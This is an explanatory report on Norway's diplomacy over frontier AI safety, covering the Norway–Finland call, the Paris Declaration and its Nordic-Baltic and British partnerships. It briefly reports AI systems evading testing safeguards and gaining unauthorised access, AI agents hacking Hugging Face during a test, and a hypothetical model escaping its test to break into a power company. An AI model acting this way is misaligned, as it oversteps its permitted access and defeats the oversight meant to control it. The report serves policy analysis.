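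The UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed that governments, businesses and charities give countries basic computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

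Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the call by Norway and Finland, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. Ranne had an interest in saying so, since Finland's president had launched the call with Støre. Mottley's account is evidence that the idea had backing in Barbados, but it does not show how much of that backing was due to Norway.

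## What does Norway want done about the most capable AI models, and with whom does it work?

Norway's fullest statement on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, is the call it launched with Finland in September 2026. The leaders who signed it want companies to test these models before release, governments to share standards and incident reports, and UN members to consider a new international institution. The call has no legal force, and none of the leading developers is Norwegian, so Norway needs partners. It has turned to its Nordic and Baltic neighbours, Britain, Canada, and the states and companies that signed a declaration in Paris in November.

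### How the call came about

Prime Minister Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, agreed on a joint appeal at a dinner for European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, only a week before its launch, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). Norway and Finland then spent the week telephoning other governments. Støre told The Wall Street Journal that he had texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes that Canada would join (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, 2026). A week is too short for twenty governments to negotiate details, which may be why the text is brief and leaves so much open.

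In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published in English on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders write that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They add that leading scientists and executives are warning that development could outpace our ability to manage the risks.

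The leaders do not name any incident, but they may have been thinking of one from that summer, when AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, mentioned the hack in its response to the week's events at the UN (Aguirre's *Statement*, 2026).

The leaders want AI to remain "under human direction, oversight and control" and to comply with international law. They also want to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

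### What the three demands would involve

Suppose an American company has built a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids, and plans to release it in a month.

The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. For example, evaluators might ask a model to break into a copy of a grid's control system. If they could use only the finished product, it might refuse and they would learn little about what it could do, so they would also need a version without the safeguards to measure the ability itself. The leaders do not define "sufficient access" or say who would choose and pay the evaluators, or who could stop the release if the results were bad.

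The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described the call as one for binding safety measures. But the leaders direct their demand for mandatory testing at companies, and only governments can make testing mandatory. Without a law, a company could set its own protocol and later relax it. Testing before deployment also comes too late for some risks. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a rule that covers only release would not have prevented the hack.

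The main tasks for governments and regional organisations are to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. If the model in the example escaped from its test and broke into a real power company, the developer could report this to the American government, which could warn Norway's. Norwegian grid operators could then look for the same weakness. Governments would first have to agree on which incidents are serious and how much detail to share, because a detailed account of an attack can help others repeat it. The leaders also want countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. That would matter to Kenya, one of the signatories, but the leaders do not say in the text who would pay for it.

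The most ambitious demand, also the most cautiously worded, is that UN members build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that trigger a further step. For example, the institution might set a threshold at the ability to shut down a well-defended power grid without human help. Verification would mean checking that the company had tested its model for this ability properly and reported the result honestly. If the model crossed the threshold, governments would meet.

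The text does not specify who would set the thresholds, whether the governments could order anything when they met, or what would happen to a country that ignored them. A Norwegian summary of the call, which Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reproduced from the news agency NTB, makes the institution sound stronger by having it summon states that cross the limits. The English text describes something closer to an emergency meeting than a hearing, in which states discuss models that have crossed the thresholds.

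Støre compared AI with nuclear technology, which led to the non-proliferation treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The comparison suggests what he hopes for, but IAEA inspectors mostly check physical material, under agreements that states have accepted. A model is software that people can copy, and testing may not reveal everything it can do. Inspectors could more easily find the large data centres where companies train models, though the call does not propose inspecting them. An institution with a right to inspect would also probably need its own treaty. The Council of Europe convention could not serve this purpose, since it largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use.

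### Who signed, and who did not

Twenty-two leaders backed the call at its launch. They were European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and 21 leaders from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

Six of the countries are Nordic or Baltic: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia and Norway. Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain also signed, as did Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Counts in the press differ slightly, but the launch press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries.

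Von der Leyen's signature did not commit the EU's 27 members, and only eight of them signed at the launch. Sweden and Lithuania were the only Nordic and Baltic states that did not sign then. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day either, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

The call stayed open to other countries. About 30 had signed by 2 November 2026, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). The article also reports that Norway was urging the EU to focus on concrete results on AI.

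The absence of the United States and China matters most, because their companies build most of the frontier models. Støre acknowledged that progress depends heavily on the two countries, but said that both also had deep unease about AI's destructive potential. The day after the launch, President Trump told the UN that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. China did not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

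Støre left open whether the work should continue at the UN or more regionally. He also pointed to the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, which was working on ideas under French leadership. He noted that a G7 agreement would include the United States. It would leave out China, however. A UN institution could include both countries, but Trump had rejected that option.

### Would an appeal change anything?

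Støre said that Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had welcomed the call when they spoke two days before the interview. This is Støre's account of a private conversation, but it fits Guterres's later address to world leaders on 22 September, in which he called for "responsible pacing" of AI.

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the week's appeals from world leaders but wanted governments to act at once. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called on every country to require licences for AI companies, granted only if they guaranteed that their systems were safe and controllable. Companies would be liable for harm, executives could face criminal charges for significant harm, and countries would shut out companies that failed basic safety requirements. Aguirre also wanted to halt the most dangerous developments, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.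 On 28 September the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to the call itself by urging pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

The two sides disagree partly about speed. Stubb described three choices (competing, cooperating or slowing development) and preferred cooperation. Støre came closer to the institute's position when he said the most advanced models must be developed at a pace that lets people keep control. But the call contains no request to slow or stop development.

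They also differ on who should act. Any government could introduce the institute's measures without waiting for the United States or China, but Norway would find this hard to do alone. It is a small market that a developer could give up, and once it adopts the EU's AI Act, it will have limited room for rules of its own. The EU would be in a much better position to use access to its market as leverage, so Norway's pressure on the EU matters.

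On the day of the launch, an interviewer on the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Digitalisation Minister Torgeir Micaelsen what an appeal changes. Micaelsen did not really dispute the implied doubt. According to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, he answered that Norway has little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it has, because a few companies in a few countries carry out the most advanced research while the consequences are global. That is a reason for making the appeal but not evidence that it will work, which is better judged by what Norway and the others have done since.

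At home, the government has begun a new strategy for AI and AI safety. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that the government met with experts and organisations, whose advice will also inform the follow-up to the call.

### The Paris Declaration

The most substantial follow-up abroad came in Paris on 9 November 2026, when Norway signed a declaration with Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) cites the September call as one of the efforts it builds on. Britain, France and Japan had not signed the call when it was launched, and its signatories included no companies. The American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris declaration, and neither did Google or Meta.

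The declaration goes further than the call in some respects. Developers commit to having a way to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", and to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees of AI companies.

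The wording on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with existing practices. If the company with the power-grid model had signed, it would have promised to disclose the danger it knew about but kept some freedom to decide how much outsiders could test. The signatories also commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the effect of this commitment depends largely on whether those authorities adopt strict standards.

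The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about them, and will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They do not mention capability thresholds or a new UN institution. Norway has therefore made some progress on testing and reporting with important companies, but the Paris text does not take up its largest proposal.

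### The Nordic and Baltic countries

Norway began cooperating with its neighbours on AI before it became concerned about frontier models, and for most of that time the cooperation had other aims. Nordic and Baltic ministers issued a joint declaration on AI in 2018. Its aims included better skills, wider access to data, ethical guidelines, and standards for privacy and security, according to an OECD summary, *Declaration on AI in the Nordic-baltic Region* (2025). The ministers also wanted to give AI a prominent place in European talks on the digital market and to avoid unnecessary regulation. Support for mandatory testing eight years later is compatible with that last aim, since a government can think such testing necessary, but the emphasis has clearly changed.

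Much of the work goes through the Nordic Council of Ministers, where the Nordic governments cooperate and often invite the Baltic states to join them. In 2023 the Nordic prime ministers asked their ministers responsible for Nordic cooperation to track the use of AI to spread disinformation and to explore a joint taskforce, according to *Nordic digital resilience* (2023), from the Icelandic Prime Minister's Office.

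Interest in using AI grew the following year. More than 100 leaders from government, business and research met in Copenhagen in August 2024 to propose joint priorities, according to the Nordic-Baltic High-Level Forum on AI Readiness (2025). In November, the digital ministers met in Stockholm to discuss cooperation on AI. Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development wanted closer links between policy, science and industry, so that the countries could exchange resources, knowledge and data more easily.

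A Nordic expert group on ethical AI had also recommended a Nordic-Baltic AI centre. As a first step, Nordic Innovation, an organisation under the Nordic Council of Ministers, funded a pilot project that led to New Nordics AI, a platform for cooperation, expertise and policy development. Five national organisations take part, none of them Baltic. They are TEK Norge from Norway, AI Sweden, AI Finland, Digital Dogme from Denmark and Almannarómur from Iceland, according to norden.lt, the website of the Nordic Council of Ministers' office in Lithuania. The platform could help companies and public agencies adopt AI, but it is not a laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities.

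Ministers from the eight countries met again in Copenhagen on 6 November 2026 and adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it relies on. They concluded that the region depends too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services and infrastructure. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that they pointed to closer cooperation on buying cloud connectivity and protecting subsea cables. At the same meeting, Micaelsen announced that the safety of the most advanced AI models would be Norway's main priority when it chairs the digital cooperation in 2027. Norway will use the year to follow up the September call. Its other priorities are digital security, sovereignty and a more integrated region.

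A country that depends on a few foreign providers has less power to insist on safety. A Norwegian agency that found a serious fault in a model might have to keep using it if there were no alternative. Norway gave a similar reason for its March 2026 statement with Canada. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI* (2026) reports that Tung, then the minister, wanted to work with trusted allies to secure good options in AI and large language models.

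Norway will have to fit its priority into a programme that the Nordic and Baltic countries designed for other purposes. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Nordic-Baltic Co-operation Programme for Digitalisation 2025–2030* (2024) aims to make the region the most digitally integrated by 2030. Its three goals are the digital and green transition, a secure and connected region, and a human-centred digital transformation. Work on frontier models could come under the last two.

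As chair, Norway can put the subject on the agenda but cannot oblige the others to act. Two of the seven countries it needs to persuade, Sweden and Lithuania, did not sign the call at its launch. The eight countries could take the modest step of agreeing on how to report AI incidents to one another, which would put one of the call's demands into practice without waiting for the UN.

### Britain

Unlike the Nordic platform, Britain can offer Norway a government body that specialises in testing advanced models. On 12 November 2026, Micaelsen and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a statement of intent in Oslo. They announced it during a forum aboard HMS Prince of Wales, a British aircraft carrier, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026).

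The ministers want closer cooperation between Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, a national hub within the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency that promotes responsible AI. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two bodies will share good practice on security, testing and evaluation, as well as knowledge of what advanced systems can do and the risks they pose. On cybersecurity, they will involve the responsible national agencies, Britain's NCSC and Norway's NSM.

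This could help with a practical weakness in Norway's position. Norway wants independent evaluators to examine frontier models, but AI Norway's job is to promote the responsible development and use of AI, which is much broader than testing. British experience could help its staff judge a developer's safety claims. In the power-grid example, they might learn how to design a test or read test results. The statement does not promise them access to any company's model or a place in British tests.

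Under the plan, Britain's Taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI will also look for military AI systems to develop, test and use together. The two governments will explore secure commercial hosting for national computing resources and public services, and opportunities to try out new AI chips from either country. They also want their approaches to international AI governance, including on advanced AI, to work better together. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chairs the G20. Norway may therefore gain an ally more influential than itself.

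The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and the ministers committed only to "explore" most of these areas. The work is subject to the two countries' available resources. Norway's government said the two sides aim to follow the statement with a memorandum of understanding that would specify the cooperation, according to Xinhua.
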